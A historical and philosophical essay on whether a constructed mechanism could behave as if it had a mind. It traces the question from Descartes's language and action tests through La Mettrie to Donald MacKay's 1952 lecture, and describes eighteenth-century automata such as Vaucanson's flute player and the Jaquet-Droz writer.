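# Could a Constructed Mechanism Behave as if It Had a Mind? The Artificial-Man Question from Descartes to the 1950s

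## The question MacKay put in 1952 and the words it uses

The artificial-man question is whether people could build a thing that moves, acts, speaks and reasons as a human being does, so that it behaves as if it had a mind. René Descartes gave reasons for saying no in 1637, and philosophers were still arguing when the first electronic computers appeared in the 1940s. On 17 November 1952 the physicist Donald MacKay, who was inclined to say yes, read a paper on the question at Caxton Hall in Westminster to the Victoria Institute, a Christian learned society, which printed it the following year. In that paper, *From Mechanism to Mind*, MacKay (1953) asked whether anyone could in principle construct an artificial mechanism "which should behave as if it had a mind". He also explained why the question had for so long seemed hardly worth asking.

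MacKay was thirty. He came from Lybster, a fishing village in the far north of Scotland, took a physics degree at St Andrews in 1943 and then worked for the Admiralty for three years. According to DeLashmutt's *Donald MacCrimmon MacKay*, he had lectured in physics at King's College London since 1946 and had finished a doctorate in 1951 on high-speed analogue computers, which represent the quantities in a problem by physical magnitudes such as voltages. In 1960 he moved to Keele, where he helped found a department of communication and neuroscience. He died in 1987.

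MacKay's war work had led him to the subject. Husbands and Holland's *The Ratio Club* reprints his account. He had designed artificial sense organs for naval gun-directors and worked on circuits that could simulate events in the outside world well enough to guide a ship or a missile. When people began to call computers "electronic brains" in the later 1940s, he felt sure that the brain was not a digital computer. He doubted that it was an analogue computer of the usual kind either. He wondered what kind of system it was, and called this "the beginning of my slippery slope into brain research".

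From 1949 MacKay belonged to the Ratio Club, a dining club of twenty-one mostly young scientists who met in the basement of a London hospital to discuss cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its members included the mathematician Alan Turing, the psychiatrist Ross Ashby and Grey Walter, a brain researcher who built small mobile robots. MacKay helped name the club. One of his suggestions was the "MR Club", for *machina ratiocinatrix*, Latin for "reasoning machine".

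The Victoria Institute was a very different audience. In a circular of 24 May 1865, its founders proposed a society of people "professedly Christians" who would defend revealed truth against "the oppositions of science, falsely so called". In practice it was looser than this suggests. Stunt (1965), in *The Victoria Institute*, notes that it never bound its members to one reading of Scripture, and that the first paper defended evolution as compatible with the biblical account of creation. Members liked geology and, later, biblical archaeology, but papers on physics and philosophy tended not to interest them. Stunt adds that between the wars a few clergymen and "a galaxy of military and naval gentlemen" did much of the talking.

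MacKay seems to have drawn a more scientific audience. The theoretical chemist Charles Coulson chaired the meeting, and of the seven other people whose comments the Institute printed, four had the title of doctor and only one was a clergyman. Clarke (1982), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Threaten Genuine Faith?*, credits MacKay with being the first to raise the topic at the Institute. The setting also explains why MacKay took care to argue that nothing in his proposals threatened the Christian doctrine of man.

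The lecture was one of several related papers. In 1949 MacKay privately circulated a note on combining digital and analogue computing, and in November 1950 he read *Mind-like Behaviour in Artefacts* to the Philosophy of Science Group. The full article, *Mindlike behaviour in artefacts* (1951), drew replies from M. H. Pirenne and W. Mays, and MacKay answered Mays in 1953. He presented "Mentality in Machines" in July 1952 at a conference of philosophers in Birmingham, whose papers make up the Aristotelian Society's *Men and machines*. The American Scientific Affiliation's bibliography of his work also lists an unpublished talk from October 1952 and a 1965 chapter that merges "Mentality in Machines" with the Victoria Institute lecture.

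### From explaining people to building them

MacKay began with the question of whether human beings are themselves mechanisms, a debate he called as old as the Greeks. He thought the trouble started with the word "cause". When a rolling stone hits another stone, the second one moves, and when I decide to move my finger, the finger moves. Both look like cases of one thing depending on another, so people used the same word for both.

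Then physics advanced, and it began to look as if a handful of forces could account for every physical event. Meanwhile, physiologists traced more and more bodily movements back to events in the nervous system. If an unbroken chain of physical causes moves the finger, it is hard to see what the decision to move it contributes. There was also evidence that the body affects the mind. People had always known that a blow to the head can derange thought and that drugs can alter character, and researchers gradually tied even fundamental features of personality to the chemistry and electricity of the body. Some people began to whisper that mind was a "mere epiphenomenon" (a by-product with no effects of its own) and man a "mere automaton".

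The artificial-man question is the converse, namely whether someone could make a mechanism act like a human being. MacKay presented this as a natural companion to the older debate, but he added that the question arises if the brain is in some sense a physical mechanism, "or even if it were not". An answer to one question therefore need not settle the other. Someone who believes in an immaterial soul might still expect a clever enough artefact to imitate everything that people do, while someone who thinks that people are entirely mechanisms might doubt that anyone will ever understand them well enough to make a copy.

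Why, then, had the converse question lain idle? MacKay's answer contains three separate historical claims, and he ran them together in a few lines.

One concerns engineering. For a long time, he said, there was hardly any technical means of giving an artificial man human powers of "locomotion and action, let alone of thought and dialogue". Builders could not make a figure walk about and handle things as people do, and they were even further from making one that could think or hold a conversation.

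MacKay said that once engines had made the problem of moving limbs trivial, critics ridiculed the mental limitations of "any foreseeable artefact". They had two main complaints. The first was that an artefact could not modify its responses. A musical box, for example, plays the tune pinned on its cylinder whatever the listener does. The second was that it could not reason like a human being, working from what it had been told to a conclusion that nobody had put there beforehand. The word "foreseeable" means that the critics were dismissing machines that did not yet exist as well as those that did.

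The last claim concerns the word "machine", which, according to MacKay, came to mean a servile mechanism. Such a device may carry out its designer's purposes faster or with more force than the designer could, but it is "without any power of forming or adopting purposes of its own". He added that this was so "more or less by definition". If the definition holds strictly, no invention could count against it, because a device with purposes of its own would not be a machine.

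Each of these claims needs different evidence. The claim about means depends on what builders could make and when, the claim about ridicule on what critics wrote, and the claim about the word on how people used it. MacKay gave none of this evidence in his sketch. He named no critic and did not date the change in meaning. The closest he came to a chronology was saying that two nineteenth-century developments had eventually transformed the prospects: self-adjusting controls, such as James Watt's steam governor, and George Boole's symbolic logic.

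MacKay wrote that during the idle period the question "had scarcely an academic interest". People usually call a question academic when its answer would make no practical difference, and "scarcely" means this one had even less interest than that. He meant that the answer mattered little while nobody could build an artificial man, not that the question was nonsense or had no answer. Knowing the answer would not have changed how any craftsman worked, and nobody was going to meet an artificial man and have to decide how to treat him.

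By 1952 electronic computers could solve in seconds problems that took people months, and MacKay thought the question had "at last arisen in realistic terms". He meant that people now had working devices to reason from, not that artificial men were on the way. He regretted the name "electronic brains", and remarked that it was already going out of fashion to offer computers as good models of the brain. Thirty years later, Clarke called the questions of that time "largely hypothetical", since the computers of the day were slow and clumsy and did little beyond repetitive calculation.

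### Artefact, automaton, artificial man

If "machine" means a thing with no purposes of its own, then a machine could not form a purpose, by definition. MacKay therefore used another word, "artefact", which he glossed as "artificial construct". In ordinary English a chair is an artefact, but MacKay meant only mechanisms. The term leaves open what the mechanism is made of, what shape it has and whether it can have aims. In the abstract of his 1950 paper he also wrote of an "artificial organism", with much the same meaning.

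"Automaton" is a much older word for a device that moves by itself once someone has set it going. A clock is an automaton, though the famous examples are shaped like people or animals. MacKay uses the word disparagingly in his lecture when he describes the fear that man might be a "mere automaton". The idea of making living things artificially was also old. Husbands, in *Machine Intelligence*, points out that Thomas Hobbes discussed the possible creation of artificial animals in the seventeenth century.

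An artificial man is an imagined artefact with the full human range of movement, action, speech and thought. A clockwork figure that writes a sentence with a real pen is an automaton. To be an artificial man, it would also have to decide what to write and be able to answer a question about what it had written. Unlike automata, which existed and drew crowds, the artificial man existed only in argument. The word "artefact" covers both, as well as things that look nothing like a person, such as a room-sized computer.

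### Two distinctions

MacKay asked only whether a mechanism could *in principle* *behave as if* it had a mind. Someone can answer yes without claiming that anybody will ever build such a mechanism, or that it would have a mind if they did.

To behave as if one had a mind is to do what we take as evidence of a mind when a person does it. MacKay similarly spoke of characteristics "that in a human being we should regard as evidence of mentality". But such evidence can mislead. An actor weeping on stage behaves as if grieving but may feel no grief. The absence of evidence can mislead too, since a patient who is awake but completely paralysed has a mind and gives no sign of it.

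MacKay did not always distinguish behaving as if one had a mind from having one. Shortly after asking about behaviour, he asked whether an artificial mechanism could "be said to have a mind". His conclusions were more careful. He claimed that an artefact's behaviour could in principle meet any test for mental attributes that people can specify. But he did not contend that anyone must credit such an artefact with "mentality", only that the contrary was "not proven".

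The other hedge separates what the laws of nature and logic allow from what people can make. Multiplying two billion-digit numbers by hand is possible in principle, using the rules children learn at school, but nobody would live long enough to finish. MacKay placed the artificial man in the same position. He wrote in 1950 that building one was "doubtless impracticable", and in 1952 he told the Victoria Institute that the brain has some ten thousand million elements and that an artefact to match it would be impracticably complex. He did not think this mattered to the argument, because his philosophical concern was only with questions of principle.

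Several of MacKay's listeners and correspondents were uneasy about the phrase "in principle". J. T. Aitken granted that in theory a machine can do anything, but observed that such projects usually fail on details like "accommodation and power". H. Martyn Cundy asked whether there was any difference between "construct in principle" and "imagine". In his printed reply, MacKay said only that the problem is soluble in principle and "not trivial", but his lecture suggests a better answer. People can imagine a wheel that turns for ever and drives a mill, but physics rules it out. MacKay rested his claim on "known physical mechanisms", devices that already worked and that a designer could combine on a larger scale. This standard is stricter than being able to imagine the machine, but it doesn't require a detailed design.

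R. J. C. Harris noticed that MacKay also applied "in principle" to knowledge. The lecture leaves open whether people could "even in principle" understand human personality deeply enough to list everything an artefact still lacked, and Harris asked what that meant. MacKay replied that analysing a personality disturbs it, and that he suspected the disturbance might be impossible to remove, like the uncertainty physicists meet when they observe an atom. So physics might permit a fully human artefact even though nobody could ever write its specification.

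## Descartes's two tests for telling a machine from a person

In 1637, three centuries before MacKay's lecture, Descartes made the most careful case that artefacts have mental limits. In *A Discourse on Method*, he imagined a machine in the shape of a man and gave two tests that would expose it. He called the tests "most certain", but his reason for them was a judgement about what is possible in practice, and much of the later argument depends on how well that judgement supports them.

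### What Descartes expected of a machine

Part V of Descartes's *Discourse* summarises a treatise in which he tried to explain the living body by the same mechanical principles as the rest of nature. He had finished the treatise but held it back after the Church condemned Galileo. University teaching at the time gave plants and animals souls, a vegetative soul for growth and digestion and a sensitive soul for perception and appetite. Descartes explained these functions without either soul. In his physiology a very fine fluid, the "animal spirits", rises from the heart to the brain and flows from there through the nerves into the muscles.

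*God's Machines* (Wheeler, 2008) describes how this system produces behaviour. A touch on the skin tightens a thread inside a nerve, and the thread opens a pore in the brain. Spirits then rush through the pore to a muscle and move the limb. No step requires a soul. Descartes also mentioned that severed heads keep moving and biting the earth for a short while.

The machinery could even learn in a limited way. As Wheeler notes, the spirits reshape the brain as they flow through it, which changes the response to the next touch. Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, quotes a letter of 1630 in which Descartes guessed that a dog whipped half a dozen times to violin music would howl and flee the next time it heard the tune. MacKay's musical box is therefore a poor picture of what Descartes meant by a machine. Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*,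 takes the tests to assume that a machine can never acquire new responses, but that is hard to reconcile with the dog example.

### The artificial ape and the artificial man

Descartes held that if someone built a machine with the organs and outward shape of an ape, we would have no way to tell it from a real one. He could accept this because he thought the real ape was a machine too, though a far better one than any craftsman could make.

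Descartes thought that even if a machine looked like a human being and imitated human actions as closely as practically possible, we could still tell it was a machine. Philosophers call his two methods for doing so the language test and the action test. Erion (2001), in *The Cartesian Test for Automatism*, credits these names to the philosopher Keith Gunderson.

To pass the language test, a thing must be able to put words together in reply to the meaning of whatever anyone says to it. Descartes allowed that a machine might utter words, and even words that suited what was happening to its body. It might ask what you wanted if you touched it in one place, and cry out that you were hurting it if you touched it in another. But he did not think it could vary its words to suit whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest human beings can. If a fishmonger says she has nothing to sell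 because her brother's boat sank on Tuesday, an ordinary customer will ask whether the brother is all right. A mechanism that only produces a set cry when touched could not reply to her in this way.

The action test is whether the thing can act suitably in all the circumstances of life. A machine might do many things as well as we do, or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it was not acting from knowledge. A clock keeps time more accurately than any person, but we do not think it intelligent, because it can do nothing else.

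Descartes called reason a "universal instrument" because a person can apply it to any occasion, including one that has never come up before. A bodily organ, by contrast, needs a particular arrangement for each particular action. A machine that had only organs to rely on would therefore need an enormous number of arrangements to handle the variety of occasions in life. Descartes concluded that it is "morally impossible" for any machine to contain enough of them. It would eventually meet an occasion for which it had no arrangement, and its behavior would then show that it was a machine.

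Wheeler points out that this explanation doesn't mention speech. He therefore treats the language test as a special case of the action test, because conversation is one of the things people do, and an especially varied one. However, in the French text and Massey's translation in *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)*, Descartes wrote that one cannot *conceive* of a machine that answers everything said to it, which sounds stronger than "morally impossible". He gave no separate reason for the stronger claim, and the argument about organs is the only support for either test.

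### What "morally impossible" means

Something is "morally impossible" in Descartes's sense if nobody needs to allow for it in practice; the phrase has nothing to do with ethics. It corresponds to his idea of moral certainty, which he explained in *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), in a passage that Abramson quotes. Something is morally certain when it is certain enough for ordinary life, even though it might conceivably be false. People who have never been to Rome do not doubt that it is a town in Italy, though everyone who told them so could have been deceiving them.

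Wheeler follows the Descartes scholar John Cottingham in calling Descartes's claim about organs an empirical bet. Descartes looked at the machines he knew, estimated how many parts a full imitation of human life would take, and judged that no machine could hold them. On this reading, later science could prove him wrong, so in MacKay's terms Descartes's argument leaves the artificial man possible in principle.

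Descartes also wrote in the *Discourse*, as a firm view rather than a probable one, that the rational soul cannot come from the power of matter and that God must create it expressly. If so, a machine lacks a soul unless God adds one, however well it talks. But we cannot tell from this how well a machine will talk, so the view could not replace the tests.

Abramson distinguishes two readings of what Descartes would have concluded if a machine had passed the language test. On the first, passing makes it very probable that the thing tested has a soul, but you could still open it, find only wheels, and withdraw the conclusion. Descartes could then keep his theory of mind and treat this machine as a rare exception. On the second, he was almost certain of a general law that no mere machine can pass, and a single machine that did would refute it. Abramson prefers the second reading. He argues that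 whoever can build one talking machine can copy it, and that with enough copies, the ability to talk would no longer be good evidence of a soul. Gunderson, whom Abramson quotes, doubted that Descartes would have conceded so easily, and thought he would sooner have said that a generous God had granted the inventor an extra soul for his invention.

Newman goes further and argues that nothing can pass these tests. He compares them to unmasking. If the tester catches the machine in a stupid answer, he learns that its earlier clever answers were mechanical too, but if he doesn't, he learns only that the mask is a good one. Newman has a point, because "whatever is said" includes an unlimited number of remarks, and no conversation can cover them all.

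A 1646 letter from Descartes to the Marquess of Newcastle fits poorly with this view. In it he said that none of our outward actions can show that the body contains a thinking soul, except words or other signs that bear on the topic at hand and express no passion. That sounds very much like a test one can pass. Newman replies that the letter is brief and leaves too much unexplained to count for much. But by his own account it is the only place where Descartes discussed such a test, so it is hard to dismiss.

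Descartes's language test was still being discussed when MacKay took up the subject. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson retold it with approval in a lecture on mechanical men. Abramson found Turing's copy of that lecture in a Cambridge archive. Beside the passage on Descartes was a pencil line so heavy that it had dented the next five pages. Turing published his imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers, in 1950.

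### Counting the things one might say

Descartes gave no figures, but a simple calculation shows the scale of the problem. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, possible remarks exactly 30 words long. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If a machine needed a separate organ for each remark, it would use up the atoms of about ten billion universes, even if each organ were a single atom.

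Nearly all of those remarks are gibberish, but even if only one in a billion makes sense, that leaves 10⁸¹, ten times the number of atoms. The right answer to a remark also often depends on what came before it. If the machine has to take account of the previous remark as well, the number of cases, gibberish included, rises to 10¹⁸⁰.

(Descartes himself would not have counted atoms. As Newman notes, he did not believe in them, and his physics put no lower limit on how small a working part could be. This may be one reason why he stopped at "morally" impossible, since he would not have wanted to say what God could or could not fit into a body.)

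The calculation rules out a machine that has a separate arrangement for each response, but not one that works out its responses by a general procedure. For example, a list of every sum of two numbers of up to thirty digits would need 10⁶⁰ entries, too many for anyone to write down. But a child who knows the hundred sums of single digits and the rule for carrying can do any of them. The child reuses a small stock of parts, which is more or less what Descartes meant by a universal instrument, and nothing in the idea of a machine prevents it from doing the same.

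So the argument assumes that a machine is a collection of special-purpose devices, each good for one kind of task. Wheeler exposes this premise by separating several senses that "machine" had for Descartes. In the broadest sense, a machine is any material system that runs by blind physical causes. Descartes's conclusion requires the narrower, special-purpose sense, which fitted every machine he had seen. Wheeler adds that a special-purpose device can be more than a fixed table of stimuli and responses, since the dog's brain changes with experience. But a device that adapts within one kind of task is still confined to that kind, and Descartes was concerned with how many kinds a machine could handle. The general-purpose computer is a machine only in the broad sense. The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo had already criticized Descartes over this passage in 1914, before any such computer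 existed.

By the same calculation, MacKay's ten thousand million elements are also far too few for a brain to store its replies one by one. Descartes inferred that something other than the brain does the reasoning. Anyone who thinks the brain does it has to infer instead that the brain uses general procedures, and so that there is at least one material thing to which his argument does not apply.

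A general procedure would be enough, but finding one is hard. Addition is easy because the rule for carrying always applies and only the digits on the page matter. In life, most of the difficulty lies in knowing what matters. Wheeler illustrates this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's story about a robot that has to fetch its power supply from a room with a bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon carrying the power supply, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that checks every side effect of a plan before acting. This robot never moves, because the side effects are endless and almost all of them are irrelevant. Rules of thumb for picking out the relevant ones do not obviously help, since the robot would then need to know which rules were relevant. Researchers call this the frame problem.

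Wheeler concluded that mechanists face a dilemma. If they build a general-purpose reasoner, they face the frame problem, and if they build a collection of special-purpose devices, they face Descartes's objection. Wheeler was writing in 2008, mainly about programs that searched through stored facts and rules, and machines that can converse on almost any subject have appeared since. In any case, the frame problem concerns how to build a general-purpose reasoner, and it doesn't support Descartes's premise that a machine needs one organ for each action.

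### What the action test measures

Since people have paid more attention to the language test, it is less clear what the action test is supposed to detect. According to Erion, the traditional view is that the test shows whether an agent acts on principles. He argues that it tests for common sense instead.

An artificial servant carrying a tray to a table might find that one of the table's legs has come off. On the traditional view, the test is whether the servant grasps a principle, such as "unsupported things fall", and acts because of it. On Erion's view, the test is whether it copes as any sensible adult would, by putting the tray on the floor or calling somebody. It need not follow any principle that it or anyone else could state.

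Descartes's own words support both readings. His remark that the machine's failures show it did not act "from knowledge" supports the traditional view, since he wanted to discover the source of the behaviour. His demand that it cope with all the occurrences of life supports Erion, since most of those occurrences are ordinary and people rarely handle them by consulting principles. Perhaps the two readings describe different parts of the same test, since the tester can observe wide-ranging common sense, which Descartes took as evidence of action from knowledge.

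Erion also thinks his reading makes the action test harder than Turing's game of written answers. This is plausible for a machine with a body, which might describe very well what to do about a broken table but still drop the tray.

Another way to resist the argument is to doubt that human reason is universal. Wheeler observes that in the standard English translation reason serves "in all kinds of situations", which ordinarily means a wide range of situations and not every one. If human reason is really a large collection of specialised tricks, with gaps, then a machine would need only a comparable collection. This reading of Descartes relies heavily on one phrase, which Massey gives as "in all situations", and the whole argument needs the stronger claim that reason works in every situation. The doubt about human reason is still worth taking seriously, because people do fail in unfamiliar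 circumstances, and a strict examiner could judge most of us to be machines.

### Animals as machines

Descartes also applied both tests to animals. He wrote that even the dullest person can put words together to make a thought understood, and that no animal can. He did not think that animals merely lacked the right organs, since magpies and parrots can pronounce words but do not speak as we do. He added that people born deaf and mute invent signs and teach them to those around them, even though they lack the use of the ordinary organs. Since speaking takes very little reason, he concluded that animals have none at all.

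Descartes used the action test to answer an argument that the essayist Michel de Montaigne had made in the previous century. Montaigne held that we should infer similar faculties from similar results, and richer faculties from richer results. Swallows choose good places to nest and bees run an orderly society, so he saw no reason to deny them judgement. Descartes replied that if an animal's superior skill at one task came from reason, the animal would have more reason than we do and would beat us at everything. Instead, it shows great skill at a few things and none at others, as a clock does. In the letter to Newcastle, he compared the swallows that come in spring to clocks.

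Newman illustrates the reasoning with a more recent example. A *Sphex* wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to the edge of her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times. The inspection looks like foresight, but an animal that inspected the burrow for a reason would surely have noticed that she had just done it.

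Trained animals needed a different answer, because they do use signs. Newman quotes Descartes telling Newcastle about a magpie taught to say good-day to its mistress. The bird gets a titbit each time it says the word, so the word expresses only its hope of eating. This is why Descartes excluded signs that express a passion. Babies are a harder case, because they fail both tests. Descartes told the English philosopher Henry More that he would not credit infants with minds either, except that he saw they had the same nature as adults. That is reasonable, but it means that even Descartes did not decide who has a mind by behaviour alone.

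People remember Descartes for concluding that animals are machines without consciousness, a view often called by its French name, the *bête-machine*. The two tests do not establish this, because they concern only reason, and a creature might feel pain without being able to reason. Newman thinks that Descartes reached the further conclusion through a principle of economy. If mechanism explains everything that animals do, then an animal soul explains nothing, and we should not suppose that there is one. Since Descartes believed that all consciousness belongs to a soul, animals without souls would also have no feelings.

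Cottingham has denied that Descartes held such a harsh view, and he can point to letters in which Descartes mentions animals' anger, fear and hunger. Newman replies that Descartes also used such words for the bodily process alone. Descartes wrote of "hunger" and "joy" in an imaginary man-machine that by definition had no soul. He also told his friend Marin Mersenne that only movements occur in animals, and not pain in the strict sense. The remark to Mersenne seems close to decisive about what Descartes believed, but it doesn't show that he was justified in believing it. The theologian Antoine Arnauld was one of the first to object. He found it incredible that light reflected from a wolf into a sheep's eyes could make the sheep run away without the help of any soul.

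### La Mettrie's reply

Julien Offray de La Mettrie, a French army doctor, thought that if animals could be explained as machines, so could human beings, whose bodies are so similar. According to Frederick the Great's eulogy for him, he came to this view during a violent fever on campaign, when he noticed how far the state of his body governed his thinking. He published *L'Homme machine* in Leiden at the end of 1747. The city's Calvinists, Catholics and Lutherans united against him over the book, and he took refuge at Frederick's court in Berlin.

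La Mettrie, in *Man a Machine*, argued that thought depends on organisation, meaning how the parts of a body fit together. When apoplexy or lethargy suppresses feeling, thinking stops too. Muscle fibres can still move after the body dies, so matter does not need a soul to move it. He compared a man to a clock that shows the motions of the planets and an ape to an ordinary watch, which has fewer wheels and springs. He considered thought so compatible with organised matter that it seemed to be a property of such matter, like electricity.

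He praised Descartes for proving that animals are pure machines, but dismissed the separate human soul as a trick to get the doctrine past the theologians. No good evidence supports this suspicion, and Descartes's long arguments for the soul count against it.

La Mettrie's medical evidence shows that thinking depends on the body, but Descartes had said that the soul is closely joined to the body and does not merely sit in it like a pilot in a ship, so he could expect a damaged brain to hamper the soul. La Mettrie also admitted that he could not see the links between matter and thought. He never directly addressed Descartes's argument about organs, and "more wheels" does not answer it, because Descartes thought it hopeless to build a machine with as many as it would need.

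Still, his position supports a better answer than the one he gave. If people are machines, then machines that pass both tests already exist, and they need no more parts than a human body has. Descartes's estimate behind "morally impossible" must then be wrong, even if nobody can yet say where. This doesn't refute Descartes, who would have denied that people are machines, but it shows that his judgment about machines depended on his view of people.

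Gunderson (1964), in *Descartes, La Mettrie, Language, And Machines*, notes that La Mettrie discussed teaching an ape to speak and later suggested that "another Prometheus" might one day make a mechanical man who could talk. La Mettrie reasoned that the inventor Jacques de Vaucanson had needed more skill to make his mechanical flute player than his mechanical duck, neither of which could speak, and would need still more to make a talking man. He thought people should no longer regard such a machine as impossible.

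## What the automata of the eighteenth century could and could not do

The automata of the eighteenth century are an obvious test of MacKay's claim that builders long lacked the means to make an artificial man, because these were the best artificial people and animals made before steam engines became common. They support some parts of his claim better than others. Their builders made great progress with arms, fingers and lips, but almost none with walking or conversation.

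### How a turning shape moves a limb

Most of these figures worked by cams, which are wheels with uneven rims. A lever rests on the rim of each cam and rises and falls as the wheel turns. A rod or chain connects the other end of the lever to an arm or a finger, so the shape of the rim determines how that part moves. A falling weight or an uncoiling spring turns the wheels.

A pinned barrel, like the one in MacKay's musical box, does the same for many levers at once. The builder fixes pins or bars to the surface of a cylinder, and a lever moves whenever a pin passes under it. A long bar holds the lever up longer than a short pin.

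If the wheel turns at a steady speed ω and its rim has height r(θ) at angle θ, then after a time t the lever stands at height r(ωt). Its position therefore depends only on the shape of the rim and the time since the start. A builder can file the rim into a new shape, which changes r and produces a new performance, but the formula has no term for what people say or do to the figure while it runs.

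### Vaucanson's flute player and duck

Jacques de Vaucanson, the inventor whom La Mettrie admired, exhibited his flute player in Paris in 1738. The engineer Conrad Cooke, in *Automata Old and New* (1893), describes its mechanism from the memoir Vaucanson read to the Academy of Sciences. A weight in the pedestal drove a train of wheels that worked several pairs of bellows and turned a barrel twenty inches across. The bellows filled three wind chests. A four-pound weight pressed on one, a two-pound weight on another, and only the weight of its own lid on the third, so the figure had three strengths of breath. The air went up a windpipe and out between movable lips, across the mouthpiece of a real flute.

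Brass bars on the barrel worked fifteen levers. Three selected the wind pressure, seven moved the fingers, four moved the lips and one moved the tongue. Flautists can get notes an octave apart from much the same fingering by changing how they blow, so the barrel had to coordinate breath, lips and fingers for every note. Cooke calculates that each lever passed over 768 inches (64 feet) of barrel in the course of twelve tunes, and the flute player could do only what the bars along that length made the levers do.

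According to the American Physical Society, the Academy judged Vaucanson's flute player "extremely ingenious", but the court flautist Johann Joachim Quantz found its playing shrill, probably because the lips did not move enough. Still, the figure played its flute as a person does, while Cooke complained that the costly mechanical musicians of his own day only waved their hands as a musical box inside them made the sound. But Vaucanson's figure could not hear itself, so it would have kept playing wrong notes on an out-of-tune flute, where a human player would have adjusted.

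Vaucanson added a pipe-and-drum player and a duck to the show later that year, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Jacques de Vaucanson*. He described the duck to English readers in 1742, in *An account of the mechanism of an automaton*, so some popular accounts are wrong to say that he first showed it on 30 May 1764.

Vaucanson's duck stretched out its neck to take corn from a hand, drank, dabbled in the water, stood up, sat down and preened. Its wings copied those of a real duck bone by bone. Once wound up, it did all of this without being touched again. It also seemed to digest. In a passage that Cooke quotes, Vaucanson was careful to claim only that the duck swallowed the corn, dissolved it and passed it out visibly changed, not that it had a perfect digestion that could nourish an animal.

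Even this more modest claim seems to have been false. In 1844 the conjuror Jean-Eugène Robert-Houdin looked inside the duck while repairing one of its wings. He found that the grain and water went down a tube into a box under the belly, which the exhibitors emptied after every three or four shows. A pump pushed out a paste of green-dyed breadcrumbs that they had loaded beforehand. By that time the duck had lain in a Berlin garret and another mechanic had already repaired it, so a later owner could conceivably have added the trick. But an owner would have had little reason to replace a stomach that could dissolve grain during a show.

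### The Jaquet-Droz writer and musician

Pierre Jaquet-Droz and his son Henri-Louis, clockmakers from La Chaux-de-Fonds in Switzerland, began showing a mechanical writer and a mechanical musician in 1774. The writer is a figure of a small boy at a desk that dips a goose quill in ink and writes on paper. Each letter requires three cams, one to move the hand from side to side, one to move it towards and away from the body, and one to press the pen down or lift it. The cams for all the letters sit in a stack inside the figure's body, above a wheel with forty adjustable pegs. The height of each peg determines how far the stack rises, and so which letter's cams touch the levers. An operator can reset the pegs to make the figure write any text of up to forty characters.

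The writing boy's text can be changed, which is an advance on the flute player, whose tunes its builder had fixed in brass. This also bears on Descartes's argument that a machine would need a separate organ for every action. Even with twenty letters, forty places allow 20⁴⁰ strings, or about 10⁵². The boy can write any of them with a few dozen sets of cams, by reusing the same parts in a different order. Clockwork could therefore produce an enormous variety of sentences.

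The mechanical writing boy can write different sentences, but it cannot choose between them. An operator decides what it will write and sets the pegs before the spring starts to unwind. If a visitor asks it a question, it continues writing the sentence already set.

The musician is a young woman who plays an organ by pressing its keys with her fingers. In a London Review of Books essay on Jessica Riskin's *The Restless Clock*, Steven Shapin recounts the sensation she caused. Her chest rose and fell as if she were breathing, she bowed gracefully, and her music seemed to move her as much as it moved her audience. One critic, who had not seen her, defied "all the machinists on earth" to make a face that expresses the passions, because he thought this takes a soul, but many who went to see her thought he was wrong.

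Both sides were partly right. The audience saw movements that go with feeling in a human performer, so the critic was wrong to think that no machine could produce them. But the same clockwork drove the musician's breathing and her playing, and her chest would have risen and fallen the same way in an empty room.

### Kempelen's speaking machine

Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian official at the Habsburg court, worked for about twenty years on a speaking machine and published a book about it in 1791. It had bellows for lungs, a vibrating reed for vocal cords and a soft funnel for a mouth. The operator squeezed the bellows with one arm, shaped the funnel's opening with the other hand, and used small levers to make hissing sounds. With practice, an operator could make it produce words and short phrases.

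Shapin mentions an argument that nobody could build a talking automaton without understanding the larynx, the glottis and the countless small movements of the tongue, and nobody had that understanding. Kempelen's machine suggests that a passable imitation of speech requires much less understanding.

Cooke left speaking machines out of his history because people worked them with keys and stops, which made them something like musical instruments rather than automata. This seems right, and it shows how little these machines did to meet Descartes's language test, since the operator arranged all the words.

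A builder could presumably have replaced the operator's hands with a barrel, as Vaucanson had replaced the flautist's, but the result would only have been a recitation. Thomas Edison's talking doll had the same limit a century later. It contained a small phonograph and repeated whatever sentence someone had spoken into it. (Cooke had hoped to present one at his lecture in 1891, but it was still on its way across the Atlantic.)

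### Figures that reacted to visitors

Some automata did react to people, including a few from antiquity. The engineer Hero of Alexandria described a figure of Hercules with a bow, facing a dragon. When somebody lifts an apple from the ground, a cord releases a trigger and Hercules shoots. Another cord opens a valve, so that water runs from an upper tank into a lower one and forces air out through the dragon's mouth with a hiss.

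Garden engineers used the same idea on a larger scale. Shapin mentions French parks of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries that squirted approaching visitors, with "eight pipes for wetting ladies from below". In his unpublished treatise on the body, Descartes described a grotto where visitors unknowingly set figures moving by stepping on certain tiles. A bathing Diana hid among the reeds, and if they followed her, Neptune came forward and threatened them with his trident. Descartes compared the water in the pipes to the animal spirits in the nerves.

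Unlike the flute player, these figures responded to what a visitor did. But the tiles responded only to weight, so a large dog would have brought out Neptune just as a person would. Pierre Jaquet-Droz went slightly further with a clock for the King of Spain, which had a mechanical dog guarding a basket of fruit. According to Cooke, the dog barked if anyone took a piece and kept barking until they put it back.

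The most elaborate case is a fortune-telling magician that Henri Maillardet exhibited in London at the beginning of the nineteenth century. A visitor chose one of twenty medallions, each marked with a question, and put it in a drawer. The magician stood up, bowed, waved his wand, consulted a book and struck a small door, which flew open to show a suitable answer. If the drawer was empty, he shook his head and sat down again.

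Cooke explains that each medallion had a hole of a different depth in its edge, and how far a pin could enter the hole determined which answer appeared. This is a look-up table, a stored list that pairs every possible input with a prepared response, and it had twenty entries. The pin measured only the hole's depth, so engraving a different question on a medallion would not have changed its answer. A builder could have added more medallions, but Descartes's objection about numbers holds for exactly this kind of machine.

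### The chess-playing Turk

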